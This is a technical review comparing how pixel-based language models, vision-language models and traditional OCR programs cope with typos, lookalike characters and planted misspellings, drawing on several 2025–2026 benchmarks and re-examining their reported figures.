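In October 2026, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned PIXEL and BERT on the same 24,000 undamaged examples for each of two tasks and kept the version of each model that did best on undamaged validation text. They tested the models on text containing keyboard-like typos from the generator by Zhao and colleagues. The number of typos was 5%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the word count. The first task, SST-2, is to decide whether a film review is positive or negative. The second, MNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Random guessing would score about 50% on SST-2 and 33% on MNLI.

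The table also includes RoBERTa, a token model like BERT but with much more pretraining, and PIXEL-tiny, a small PIXEL with 5.6 million parameters. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Model | Clean | 5% typos | 10% | 20% | 40% | Relative loss at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT | 92.3 | 89.9 | 87.5 | 84.2 | 73.5 | 20.4 |
| SST-2 | PIXEL | 85.5 | 85.2 | 85.1 | 81.7 | 82.6 | 3.5 |
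| SST-2 | RoBERTa | 93.9 | 93.3 | 91.6 | 89.0 | 86.1 | 8.3 |
| SST-2 | PIXEL-tiny | 62.7 | 63.0 | 61.6 | 62.6 | 60.9 | 2.9 |
| MNLI | BERT | 76.2 | 73.7 | 69.0 | 65.5 | 58.1 | 23.7 |
| MNLI | PIXEL | 62.2 | 60.9 | 61.1 | 60.5 | 57.8 | 7.2 |
| MNLI | RoBERTa | 83.2 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 72.8 | 67.2 | 19.2 |
| MNLI | PIXEL-tiny | 36.4 | 36.0 | 35.6 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 1.4 |

Typos reduced PIXEL's accuracy far less than BERT's, but PIXEL overtook BERT only when typos were frequent. On film reviews, BERT led by 2.5 points at a typo rate of 20% and trailed by 9.1 points at 40%. A straight line between those results puts the crossing at about 24%, or one typo for every four words. On MNLI, PIXEL never overtook BERT, though the two were effectively tied at a typo rate of 40%, with PIXEL at 57.8% and BERT at 58.1%. PIXEL's score on film reviews was higher at 40% typos than at 20%, so differences of about a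 point probably mean little.

At the 40% rate on MNLI, the two models answered almost the same number of questions correctly, yet their relative losses were 23.7% and 7.2%. Relative loss makes a weak model look better than it is, and PIXEL-tiny is an extreme case. It has the smallest loss on both tasks but is barely better than guessing on MNLI.

A fairer calculation divides each model's drop in accuracy by how far its accuracy on clean text exceeded guessing. At the 40% rate, BERT lost 44% of that margin on film reviews and PIXEL lost about 8%. On MNLI, the losses were 42% and 15%. PIXEL still lost less by this measure, so its lower accuracy on clean text doesn't explain its advantage.

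For badly typed English, a stronger token model is still the better choice. RoBERTa scored 86.1% on film reviews at the 40% typo rate, slightly more than PIXEL scored with no typos. On MNLI, RoBERTa scored 67.2% at the heaviest noise, while PIXEL scored 62.2% on clean text. Tang and colleagues had no PIXEL model with pretraining comparable to RoBERTa's. Reading pixels also did not guarantee a smaller loss from typos. PIXEL-M4, a version pretrained on four languages, lost 9.2% of its clean accuracy on film reviews, slightly more than RoBERTa did.

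The typo rate at which PIXEL overtakes BERT also depends on how much labelled data the models get. With 24,000 examples, PIXEL trailed BERT by 6.8 points on clean film reviews and 14.0 on MNLI. With the full training sets of 67,000 and 393,000 examples, the gaps in *Language Modelling with Pixels* were 3.0 and 5.9 points. If typos lowered scores by as many points after full training as they did after training on 24,000 examples, PIXEL would overtake BERT at a typo rate between 5% and 10% on film reviews and around 10% on MNLI. Nobody appears to have tested this.

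### The growth of token sequences

The obvious explanation for BERT's larger losses is that typos split words into more tokens. At the 40% typo rate, this lengthened BERT's input by about 29%, while PIXEL's input barely changed in length. BERT uses about 1.2 tokens per word on ordinary English, so each typo added slightly less than one token on average.

The growth in token count can be much larger with a small vocabulary. When Salesky and colleagues swapped letters in every eligible German word, their tokenizer split most words into single letters and produced 2.25 times as many tokens as for the clean text. When only 10% of words were damaged, their token-based model could often recover the meaning from the surrounding words.

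Longer input alone doesn't explain the losses. RoBERTa's tokenizer also splits misspelled words, yet RoBERTa lost less than half as much of its accuracy as BERT on film reviews, probably because more pretraining gave it more practice at interpreting unusual pieces. Tang and colleagues attribute PIXEL's robustness partly to avoiding this fragmentation and partly to its ability to get useful information from altered letters. They note that their models differ in design, pretraining data and training objective, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

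### PIXEL's unreliable fine-tuning

The typo results describe a PIXEL model that had learned its task, but PIXEL was difficult to train. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and PIXEL on 24,000 MNLI examples at six learning rates, with ten random starts at each rate. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves a model's weights. BERT learned the task in all 60 runs, and PIXEL in 33. PIXEL succeeded in nine of ten runs at a learning rate of 0.00004 and in none at 0.00005. Its average accuracy on held-out examples was 61.4% at the lower rate and 36.4% at the higher one.

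PIXEL also needed more training than BERT. These runs lasted ten passes through the training data. In a longer experiment, seven of ten PIXEL runs learned the task, reaching their best accuracy after a median of 21 passes, compared with 3 for BERT. The other three never did much better than guessing. Someone who stopped training after ten passes could easily conclude that PIXEL can't learn the task.

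Ten PIXEL runs on film reviews all fitted more than 99.8% of their training examples, but two of them scored only about 68% on validation reviews, while the other eight scored between 85.7% and 88.0%. The variation among those eight also affects the typo comparison. The PIXEL in the table scored 85.5% without typos, and one that started 2.5 points higher and lost the same amount would have tied with BERT at a typo rate of 20%.

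Tang and colleagues trace part of the problem to what PIXEL learns by redrawing patches. When they kept each pretrained model fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its output, BERT reached 86.1% on film reviews and PIXEL reached 66.7%. Full fine-tuning raised BERT to 92.3% and PIXEL to 85.9%. Before fine-tuning, information about whether a review is positive is evidently harder to extract from PIXEL.

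PIXEL did much better on MNLI when it was first trained on another language task. Tang and colleagues chose two random starts that had previously failed on MNLI and ran each five times in each condition. PIXEL succeeded in one of ten runs without earlier training, in all ten after learning to recognise paraphrases, and in nine after learning to sort Bible verses by topic. Neither task teaches a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, as MNLI requires, so the earlier training seems to have made PIXEL's knowledge of language easier to use.

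### MIXAR and lookalike letters

PIXEL can label text but can't write it. *MIXAR* (Hu, Tai and colleagues, 2026) describes a pixel-based model that does both. MIXAR predicts the next image patch from the patches before it, so its answer is a picture of a word, which a separate VLM transcribes for scoring. Hu and colleagues trained versions with 116 million and 477 million parameters on text in eight languages and compared them with GPT-2, an early English token model, and MGPT-2, a token model they trained on the same multilingual text.

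The robustness test used only lookalike substitution, in which each letter in the prompt had a fixed chance of being replaced by a similar-looking character. At a 10% chance, about four in ten five-letter words contain at least one replaced letter. The two tasks were LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, and bAbI, which gives a short account of people moving between rooms and asks where one of them is. The table shows accuracy in percent at several replacement rates.

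| Test | Model | Clean | 10% replaced | 20% | 50% | Share of clean accuracy kept at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | GPT-2 | 32.6 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 26 |
| LAMBADA | MGPT-2 | 26.2 | 7.2 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 27 |
| LAMBADA | MIXAR, 116M | 9.2 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 83 |
| LAMBADA | MIXAR, 477M | 13.4 | 9.6 | 7.4 | 1.8 | 72 |
| bAbI | GPT-2 | 41.4 | 23.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 56 |
| bAbI | MGPT-2 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 37 |
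| bAbI | MIXAR, 116M | 16.6 | 13.2 | 11.2 | 4.4 | 80 |
| bAbI | MIXAR, 477M | 34.6 | 18.6 | 11.4 | 2.2 | 54 |

With 10% of letters replaced, the MIXAR models kept 54% to 83% of their clean accuracy and the token models kept 26% to 56%. The ranges overlap because the larger MIXAR kept no larger a share than GPT-2 on bAbI, where GPT-2 also gave more right answers (23.0% against 18.6%). On LAMBADA, the larger MIXAR was slightly ahead with 10% of letters replaced. With 20% replaced, both MIXAR models led on both tests, though every model did poorly by then.

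MIXAR's clean scores are so low that small differences in them are hard to interpret. Always naming the most common room scored 18.8% on the Chinese, Japanese and Korean versions of bAbI. If the English version is similar, the smaller MIXAR did worse than that even on clean text, and the larger one was about level with it once 10% of the letters had changed. The token models' clean scores also depend on the setup, since GPT-2's score on clean English bAbI is 41.4% in one part of the paper and 26.8% in another. The evidence that MIXAR degrades more slowly is reasonably good, but that doesn't make it useful for reading damaged text.

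Hu and colleagues replaced letters only with characters that look like them in the fonts MIXAR uses. In their example, a passage looks almost the same to a human reader after the program has replaced every letter it can. MIXAR still lost most of its accuracy when only half the letters changed, so small differences in shape that a person would overlook evidently affect it.

Unfamiliar fonts can be a bigger problem than misspellings for models that read pixels, which may then fail even on correctly spelled words. MIXAR's pretraining used one main font, and its accuracy on bAbI fell sharply when Hu and colleagues rendered the questions in fonts absent from that pretraining. *Language Modelling with Pixels* also reports that PIXEL can struggle with text rendered differently from its pretraining text, though fine-tuning easily overcomes a small mismatch.

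### Drawing each token as its own image

Models that output text as images need another program to read it. The model in *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach*, from August 2025, avoids this by taking images as input and producing ordinary tokens. Its tokenizer splits a sentence into tokens from a vocabulary of 32,001, and a vector computed from a small image of each token replaces the usual embedding. The baseline is a model with the same design but ordinary token embeddings. Both were trained on English books and Wikipedia.

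The main test measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among when it predicts the next one, so lower is better. On clean LAMBADA passages, the image version scored 139 and the token version 269. With 10% of characters replaced, the image version rose to 185 and the token version to 18,581. At 50%, the image version scored 485 and the token version 79,457.

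These differences are very large, but the test removes much of the problem it is meant to measure. For the image version, it assumes that a damaged sentence divides into the same tokens as the clean one. Suppose that lookalikes replace both o's in "doctor". In the test, the image version receives one picture of the whole altered word, which still looks much like "doctor". In practice, the tokenizer would first split the altered word into several pieces, and the model would draw each piece separately and enlarge the short ones to fill their images, so the resemblance would largely disappear. The token version does receive the split word in the test, and the paper attributes its collapse to this splitting.

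The two versions may also have been predicting different things. If the image version keeps the clean text's division into tokens, its next token is presumably the correctly spelled one, whereas a token model that processes the damaged text has to predict the damaged pieces. Those pieces are hard to predict however well a model understands the sentence, so some of the rise to 79,457 may have nothing to do with reading.

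The paper acknowledges the assumption and leaves open how to split damaged text. Its results support the narrower claim that a lookalike spelling drawn as a whole word stays close to the original in the model's input. The translation system and PIXEL don't rely on this assumption because they draw the sentence without a tokenizer, which makes their robustness results more convincing.

### Relevance to large VLMs

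Large VLMs also compute their input from pixels, so the results from the small models make it plausible that swapped letters and lookalike characters disturb this input less than they disturb tokens. But unlike PIXEL, a VLM usually has a language model that learned from tokens before it received any images, and a vision encoder trained on photographs and diagrams as well as text. How closely its representation of "prbolem" matches that of "problem" depends on this training.

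Size could change the comparison in either direction. Today's language models have had far more pretraining than even RoBERTa, so token-based models may now lose much less accuracy on damaged text than BERT's results suggest. Of the two MIXAR pixel models, the larger scored higher on clean text but kept a smaller share of its score on both tests. It also scored lower than the smaller model on bAbI with 30% or more of the letters replaced. This comparison covers only two models and one kind of damage, but it gives no reason to expect the pixel advantage to grow with scale.

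Some of the small models' weaknesses probably matter less for VLMs. MIXAR was trained on text in essentially one font, while VLMs are trained on photographs, screenshots and scanned pages that contain many fonts. PIXEL's fine-tuning failures may not matter to someone who uses a VLM without fine-tuning it.

These experiments scored translations, labels, predicted words and short answers, where silently correcting a misspelling does not lower the score. None required a model to copy a misspelled word exactly.

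## Transcription tests with planted errors

To test whether a model copies misspellings or corrects them, researchers plant the misspellings themselves. A program introduces errors into some of the words in a clean text and renders the result as a sharp page image, which the model has to transcribe. The transcription is scored against the text with the planted errors.

A wrong word in the transcription of a sharp page means that the model misread the letters or that its language prior overrode them, whereas on a blurred page a guess from context may be the best anyone can do. Traditional OCR programs are a useful control because they recognise characters with little or no help from a language model. If one of them copies "prbolem" correctly, the letters were legible.

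These tests deliberately use spellings that conflict with the expected ones. For example, the benchmark in *When VLMs Trust Context* (2026) places a misspelled word in a scene that suggests the usual spelling. Its results show how models behave under that conflict, not how accurately they read in general. The same is true of tests on whole pages.

### FaithC4 in English

Lee and colleagues' FaithC4 benchmark has 500 English, 500 Chinese and 455 Korean pages of web text in 9-point type. Each page has a clean version and versions with random replacements, lookalike substitutions and, except in Chinese, scrambles. Each type of error alters 5% of characters. Random replacement changes every letter of a word, so it damages only 4.1% of the English words, compared with 7.3% for scrambles and 7.7% for lookalikes.

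Some of the lookalike substitutions don't look much alike. The program may turn an s into an a, e or z, and "standard" can become "stsndord", which most people would notice. Other substitutions, such as "rn" for "m", are hard to see in small type, so a model that reads "rn" as "m" may simply have misread the letters.

Of the 15 systems, eight are general-purpose VLMs, five are VLMs specialised in OCR, and two (Tesseract and docTR) are traditional OCR programs. The table shows each system's WER on clean English pages and how many percentage points each kind of damage added to it.

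| System | Type | Clean WER (%) | Scrambles | Lookalikes | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | General | 0.34 | +0.13 | +0.23 | −0.01 |
| docTR | Traditional | 0.55 | +0.12 | +0.45 | +0.11 |
| Tesseract | Traditional | 0.31 | +0.17 | +0.72 | +0.20 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | OCR-specialised | 0.16 | +0.61 | +0.84 | +0.10 |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | OCR-specialised | 0.14 | +1.40 | +1.10 | +0.21 |
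| Gemini-2.5-Flash | General | 2.46 | +0.97 | +1.65 | +0.68 |
| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | OCR-specialised | 3.04 | +2.47 | +1.39 | +0.53 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General | 0.40 | +1.94 | +1.98 | +0.59 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | General | 0.22 | +2.29 | +1.95 | +0.81 |
| Gemma4-E4B | General | 0.67 | +2.44 | +2.23 | +0.79 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | OCR-specialised | 1.48 | +3.19 | +1.70 | +0.64 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | OCR-specialised | 0.25 | +3.42 | +2.48 | +0.76 |
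| Qwen3-VL-4B | General | 0.30 | +3.31 | +3.04 | +1.33 |
| Gemma4-E2B | General | 0.87 | +3.44 | +3.13 | +1.13 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | General | 1.38 | +6.90 | +6.77 | +3.21 |

Traditional OCR lost at most 0.72 points, the OCR-specialised VLMs between 0.10 and 3.42, and the general VLMs up to 6.90. Lee and colleagues attribute this ordering to the strength of each group's language prior. But the groups overlap considerably. olmOCR-2-7B, a specialised model, lost more on scrambles than six of the eight general VLMs, while MinerU2.5-Pro did nearly as well as Tesseract.

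Gemini-3-Flash, a general VLM, is the clearest exception. It lost at most 0.23 points, less than either traditional program lost on lookalikes. Its English figures cover only 456 of the 500 pages, and the reason is unclear. Lee and colleagues compared each system's results only on pages where its output was usable in every version, but they list no failed English pages for this model.

Accuracy on clean pages doesn't predict which models will read damaged ones well. Qwen3.5-4B made fewer errors than Gemini-3-Flash on clean English pages but about five times as many on scrambled ones. Errors rose only slightly with random letters, partly because that version of each page has far fewer damaged words.

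### How many damaged words the models rewrote

Lee and colleagues also sorted the errors that each system made on scrambled English words. They counted an output as rewritten if it matched the original, correctly spelled word. The other categories cover outputs close to the damaged spelling, outputs that partly resemble it, and unrelated words. Rewritten words made up 58.63% of the errors for olmOCR-2-7B and 27.35% for Qwen3.5-4B. The paper's text describes these figures as shares of all the damaged words, but the categories add up to 100% and none of them covers words that a system copied correctly.

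The word error rates (WER) confirm this. Scrambling affected 7.3% of the English words. If olmOCR-2-7B had rewritten 58.63% of those, rewriting alone would have added about 4.3 points to its WER, which rose by only 3.42. LightOnOCR-2-1B's rewritten share of 53.69% would have added 3.9 points, but its WER rose by 1.40. Tesseract's shares also support this, since they are exactly what 109, 17 and 15 errors out of 141 would give, while the English pages contain about 22,000 scrambled words.

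Lee and colleagues give each system's error rate on the scrambled words in a separate table. Multiplying that rate by the rewritten share gives an estimate of how often the system rewrote a scrambled word.

| System | Scrambled words it got wrong (%) | Share of those errors that were rewriting (%) | Estimated share of scrambled words rewritten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.40 | 46.37 | 4.8 |
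| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.81 | 58.63 | 2.8 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 5.54 | 35.45 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3.95 | 31.33 | 1.2 |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | 1.96 | 53.69 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.00 | 27.35 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.37 | 23.99 | 0.8 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Tesseract | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0 |

By these figures, every system rewrote fewer than one in twenty scrambled words. The idea that some VLMs rewrite well over half of them comes from mistaking a percentage of errors for a percentage of words.

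An earlier, smaller version of the study, also by Lee and colleagues, has the same problem. They tested seven models on 1,706 documents from arXiv and GitHub and scored them with F1, which combines the share of reference words that appear in the output with the share of output words that are correct. According to the paper's text, GLM-OCR, an OCR-specialised model, predicted the original word 66% of the time when arXiv documents contained lookalikes. About 12% of the words in those documents were damaged, so restoring two thirds of the damaged words would have made about 8% of the transcribed text wrong. But GLM-OCR's F1 score fell by only 1.63 points.

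Some general VLMs did far worse in that earlier study. With lookalikes in the arXiv documents, F1 fell by 14.18 points for Qwen3-VL-4B and 12.44 for Qwen3-VL-235B, which is roughly sixty times larger. These drops are as large as the damaged share of the text, which suggests that the models got most of the damaged words wrong or made many new errors elsewhere. With random letters, the larger model lost only 1.91 points, while the smaller one lost 9.88. On lookalikes, 80.16% of the larger model's remaining errors were rewriting, compared with 64.44% for the smaller one. The larger size evidently helped the model copy strange strings but did little to stop it from correcting familiar words.

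### Words with a single wrong letter

Two other benchmarks report results as shares of the damaged words, and models do worse on both than in the FaithC4 estimates. Yao, Liao and colleagues built GlitchText in *PAR* by planting errors in familiar passages, because a model may "recite" a text it knows instead of reading the image. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested two small general VLMs on it, before any further training, in *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation*. Averaged over Chinese and English, Qwen3.5-2B copied 76.48% of the errors and corrected 14.94%, while Qwen3-VL-2B copied 83.91% and corrected 8.28%.

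CHAOS-Bench, which *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026) introduced, is much harder. Each of its 500 images of academic pages contains two or three words with one character changed. Its makers removed any change that produced another dictionary word, so every altered word is a nonsense word. Wang and colleagues found that the same untrained models reproduced only 4.02% and 2.35% of these words.

In FaithC4, by contrast, Qwen3.5-4B, a larger model from the same family, copied 97% of the scrambled words. The amount of damage is a likely reason for the difference. A word with lookalikes in FaithC4 has about four changed letters on average and looks plainly wrong, while a single changed letter leaves most of the word intact and is easy to overlook. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that Qwen3-VL-4B rewrote a word only when its internal representation of the damaged word stayed close to that of the correct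 one.

CHAOS-Bench also has a more demanding layout, and it counts a word as missed whenever the exact damaged form is absent from the output, so a model that skips a paragraph gets the same score as one that corrects the spelling in it. Skipping may have contributed to the low scores, since Qwen3-VL-2B scored 46.39 on a general test of converting document pages, against 80.06 for Qwen3.5-2B. The 4% and 2% figures show that these models rarely preserve one-letter errors, but they don't measure how often the models corrected them.

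### Errors in undamaged words

Damaging a few words also made the models less accurate on the rest of the page. Qwen3-VL-4B got 0.40% of words wrong on clean English pages, but 2.93% of the undamaged words wrong when other words on the page were scrambled. For Qwen3.5-4B, the rate rose from 0.35% to 2.18%. olmOCR-2-7B had the largest relative increase, about ninefold, from 0.42% to 3.76%. Gemini-3-Flash went from 0.35% to 0.41%, and Tesseract from 0.40% to 0.57%.

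Errors in undamaged words account for most of the rise in word error rate (WER) because undamaged words far outnumber damaged ones. An average English page has 599 words, about 44 of them scrambled. At the published rates, Qwen3-VL-4B would make about two errors in the scrambled words and 16 in the others, compared with two or three in total on the same page with no scrambled words.

The errors are mostly small. If a model had dropped whole words or lines, its edit-distance similarity would have fallen about as much as its WER rose. On scrambled pages, Qwen3-VL-4B's similarity fell by 1.02 points while its WER rose by 3.31, so a typical wrong word probably still had most of its letters right. PaddleOCR-VL-1.5's WER rose by a similar 3.19 points, but its similarity fell by 2.09, which suggests that it lost or invented longer stretches of text. It also repeated itself uncontrollably on some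 pages, which Lee and colleagues excluded.

Lee and colleagues suggest that rewriting and these spreading errors share a cause, because models that rewrite more also tend to make more errors in undamaged words. One possible cause is that a VLM predicts each new word partly from the text it has already written, so odd spellings in that text could make ordinary continuations less predictable. Yao and colleagues found that models rely less on the image as their output gets longer, which would make any such effect worse on a full page. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

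The published figures may also count some errors in scrambled words as errors in the words around them. When Lee and colleagues highlighted one scrambled word on a page and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read only that word, it failed 30.8% of the time, against 3.95% for scrambled words in full transcriptions. At the higher rate, scrambled words alone would add over two points to WER, about two thirds of the rise. The difference in tasks could explain the gap, but a program that matches output words to reference words can also assign an error to a neighbouring word, which would make errors in scrambled words look like errors that had spread. Lee and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers can check this.

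Even if every added error fell on a scrambled word, the rewriting rates would be well below those in the paper's text. In that case, olmOCR-2-7B would have got about 47% of the scrambled words wrong and, assuming the same mix of errors, rewritten about 27% of all the scrambled words.

### Chinese, Korean, Greek and Arabic

Chinese has no spaces between words, so Lee and colleagues measured character error rate (CER), which counts characters the way WER counts words. Qwen3-VL-4B did slightly better on damaged pages than on clean ones, while GPT-5.4-mini's CER rose by about 2.3 points. Gemma4-E2B's CER rose by about 8 points, but it was already 35.45% on clean pages, and only 255 of the 500 pages were usable. With clean error rates this high, many of the smaller differences probably mean little.

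Most models lost more points on Korean pages than on English ones. Averaged over the three kinds of damage, GPT-5.4-mini lost 4.18 points in Korean and 1.50 in English, and Gemini-3-Flash lost 1.61 in Korean and 0.12 in English. The amount of damage was similar in both languages, so it doesn't explain the difference.

Lee and colleagues report that traditional OCR, specialised VLMs and general VLMs rank in the same order in all three languages, but their figures support this only loosely. Tesseract was the only traditional program they could test outside English. In Chinese, five VLMs lost less than Tesseract on random characters and two lost less on lookalikes. In Korean, Tesseract lost 3.59 points on random characters, more than any VLM, and only 0.16 on scrambles. The small loss on scrambles doesn't make it a good choice for copying Korean text exactly, because it got 40.10% of the words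 wrong on clean pages.

The same kind of experiment on historical languages shows a clearer difference between VLMs and traditional programs. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight VLMs and two traditional programs, Tesseract and Kraken, on images of Ancient Greek and Arabic text with altered characters. At the heaviest damage, the VLMs' median CER rose by between 12.61 and 42.45 points in Greek and between 10.55 and 26.24 points in Arabic, while the traditional programs' rose by between 2.53 and 6.05 points. Reordering whole words, which leaves each word's image intact, raised no VLM's median CER by more than 1.65 points.

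Karamolegkou and colleagues note that the large rises are consistent with models repairing the text but could also come from difficulty with unfamiliar letter sequences. A rise of 42 points probably includes a lot of simple misreading. In Arabic, moving a letter can also change its shape, because a letter's form depends on its neighbours, but the team checked this and found that it didn't consistently explain the losses.

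The most typo-resistant system may not be the most accurate overall. On real scans of Greek books, the VLM LightOnOCR-1B matched Kraken's median character error rate (CER) of 4.1%, though Kraken had the advantage of being trained on similar material. Tesseract, at 7.5%, did worse than four of the five VLMs.

### Instructions, reasoning and model size

In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues asked general VLMs only to extract the text. In a separate test, they warned two models that the page might contain typos, scrambled words or random characters, and told them to transcribe everything exactly and correct nothing. Even without the warning, the two models' scores in this test differ from their main results, so only comparisons within the test are reliable. Qwen3-VL-4B, for instance, lost 2.04 points on scrambled words in this test without the warning and 3.31 in the main experiment.

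The instruction reduced the loss on scrambles from 2.04 to 1.07 points for Qwen3-VL-4B and from 1.48 to 1.04 for Qwen3.5-4B. But it also raised the word error rate (WER) on clean pages, from 0.29% to 0.66% for Qwen3-VL-4B and from 0.25% to 0.34% for Qwen3.5-4B. Since the loss is the difference from clean pages, part of the apparent improvement comes from doing worse on clean text. Qwen3-VL-4B's total WER on scrambled pages fell by 0.60 points, from 2.33% to 1.73%, while its WER on clean pages rose by 0.37 points. In a collection that mixes the two kinds of page, the instruction would lower that model's overall WER only if about 38% or more of the pages were as badly scrambled as these, which is true of few real collections.

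Lee and colleagues switched on the models' reasoning modes along with the instruction, but Qwen3-VL-4B wrote no reasoning and Qwen3.5-4B left its reasoning section empty. The loss on scrambles was 1.21 points for Qwen3-VL-4B and 1.07 for Qwen3.5-4B, slightly more than with the instruction alone. The test shows that these models don't reason about transcription even with these modes on, but it doesn't show whether reasoning would help them notice and keep odd spellings.

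Larger models don't reliably solve the problem either. In the Qwen3-VL family, the average rise in WER over the three kinds of damage was 0.94 points with 2 billion parameters, 1.92 with 4 billion, 1.37 with 8 billion and 1.38 with 30 billion. The Qwen3.5 family also had its smallest rise at 2 billion, although its larger models read clean pages more accurately. Lee and colleagues suggest that larger models have better vision and a stronger language prior, which have opposite effects on the rise, but they haven't separated the two.

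### Fewer visual tokens and more guessing

FaithC4's pages are small, but most of the systems tested on them use a resolution that keeps the letters clear. Visual compression instead packs as much text as possible into each visual token to save computation. DeepSeek-OCR is an OCR model designed to explore this idea. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested how much its accuracy depends on predictable text.

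DeepSeek-OCR's smallest mode, Tiny, turns a page into 64 visual tokens. Base uses 256, and Small falls between them. The Decoder's article *Baidu's "Unlimited OCR" processes dozens of document pages in one pass* gives 256 tokens for a page image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. On a page of 1,000 text tokens, each visual token must encode nearly 16 text tokens in Tiny and about four in Base. Base's density is close to that of SeeTok's strips.

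Liang and colleagues rendered 112 English pages as clean images and then altered the text in several ways. In one version they swapped two letters, not necessarily adjacent, in 5% or 10% of the words, so that "already" might become "ayreadl". In another they replaced key words with absurd ones, such as "breadflutter" for "butterfly". In the last version they replaced all the text with random strings of two to ten letters in mixed upper and lower case, keeping the length of each page. The table shows the precision of the transcriptions in percent.

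| Page content | Tiny | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 88.00 | 95.23 | 97.93 |
| Two letters swapped in 5% of words | 83.69 | 91.51 | 95.45 |
| Two letters swapped in 10% of words | 78.11 | 88.07 | 93.75 |
| Absurd words in place of key words | 76.75 | 91.56 | 97.31 |
| Random letters | 19.84 | 42.12 | 61.70 |

They also shuffled all the letters in some words, but most of the published figures for shuffling 5% of words are identical to those for 10%, so neither set is reliable.

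With letters swapped in 10% of the words, Tiny lost 9.89 points of precision and Base lost 4.18. If precision here counts words, Tiny lost about as much as it would have by getting every damaged word wrong, and Base as much as by getting fewer than half of them wrong. In one example, DeepSeek-OCR transcribed "ayreadl" as "already". The absurd words lowered Tiny's score a lot and Base's hardly at all. "Squeaker", which had replaced "Speaker", was transcribed as "Square".

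Fewer visual tokens lead to more guessing because each token holds a fixed number of values. When a token has to represent a dozen words instead of three, the encoder can't preserve every letter, and the smaller modes also start from a lower-resolution image. The remaining detail may be enough to choose between real words that fit the sentence, since the language model can rule out most alternatives. An outline that could be "already" or "ayreadl" is transcribed as "already" because the language model assigns it a much higher probability.

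By a rough estimate, the language model normally supplies much of the information needed to transcribe text. Identifying a letter chosen at random from the 52 upper- and lower-case letters takes log₂ 52, or about 5.7 bits, but a letter in an ordinary sentence takes far less because the preceding text makes most letters predictable. A page of random letters therefore requires several times as much information from the image as a page of English of the same length. A misspelling falls in between, since the image has to show which letters are wrong as well as which word the typist meant.

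As pages grew from 600 to 700 text tokens to 1,300 to 1,400, Tiny's precision fell from 98.64% to 64.22% on clean pages and from 26.81% to 8.40% on random letters. Base stayed between 60% and 64% on random letters throughout that range. Crowding explains Tiny's decline well, but not why Base got more than a third of the random text wrong even on the shorter pages.

Part of that loss is unrelated to compression. Qwen2.5-VL 72B, a large general VLM, fell from 98.69% on clean text to 56.78% on random letters, and MonkeyOCR 3B, the best end-to-end model on random letters, fell from 97.37% to 79.97%. PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional OCR system, fell only from 94.44% to 89.53%, so most of the letters were legible. Mixed case makes reading harder for any reader, since a lower-case v and a capital V differ mainly in size.

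Liang and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that most of DeepSeek-OCR's accuracy in the compressed modes comes from "linguistic hallucination". A model that combines a blurry impression of the page with knowledge of English is still reading the page, and it couldn't reproduce 88% of an unfamiliar text from its knowledge of English alone. The results do show that scores on clean text are a poor guide to how a compressed model will handle a name, a code or a typo.

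### Where rewriting helps and where it does harm

Someone searching a scanned archive for "problem" will find more pages if the OCR model has turned "prbolem" into "problem". Question answering also benefits, as long as the correction is right. Tu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) tested both transcription and question answering in *Fico*, a benchmark of long documents rendered as images. They found that question answering held up better as they packed the text more densely or lowered the resolution, because a model loses fine details before it loses the general meaning.

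*Can Vision-Language Models Handle Long-Context Code?* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared code drawn as compressed images with code shortened by deleting less relevant parts. At similar compression, models did much better with the images when summarising long modules, where a broad view of the code matters. They did worse with the images on tasks that need exact symbols, since a single wrong operator can break a program.

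DeepSeek-OCR answers questions about a page poorly. Liang and colleagues found that it got only about 20% of four-option questions right from images, when guessing would earn 25%. It scored only 27.7% when they gave it the same documents as plain text, so its failure has more to do with what its makers trained it to do than with the images. Liang and colleagues instead blame the compression.

Correcting misspellings does harm when the exact spelling matters. In a contract, a misspelled name may matter to a dispute over who signed. In a medical record, a one-letter error in a drug name may indicate a different drug, and a reader who sees a confident correction won't know to check. Mahfouz's *The Legal OCR Trust Gap* describes contract-review systems that give a VLM both the page image and a separate OCR transcript, and notes that legal work depends on their faithfulness to the original.

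For historians, a misspelling can be evidence of how someone spoke or how much schooling they had. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, VLMs corrected misspellings in old Uruguayan documents inconsistently, while docTR kept the original spelling but made recognition errors. Those errors are often easier to spot because they tend to produce nonsense. Karamolegkou and colleagues warn that plausible substitutions can enter digital editions and search indexes as if they were faithful transcriptions, and recommend human review where accuracy matters.

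Codes and serial numbers are common examples of text that a model's language prior doesn't help it read. Lee and colleagues tested how well systems could extract ten-character Amazon product codes from 150 real product-compliance documents. Some systems read the page images directly. In the others, an OCR program transcribed the page and a text model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picked out the codes. The median F1 score was 93.5% for the two-step systems and 68.6% for the direct ones.

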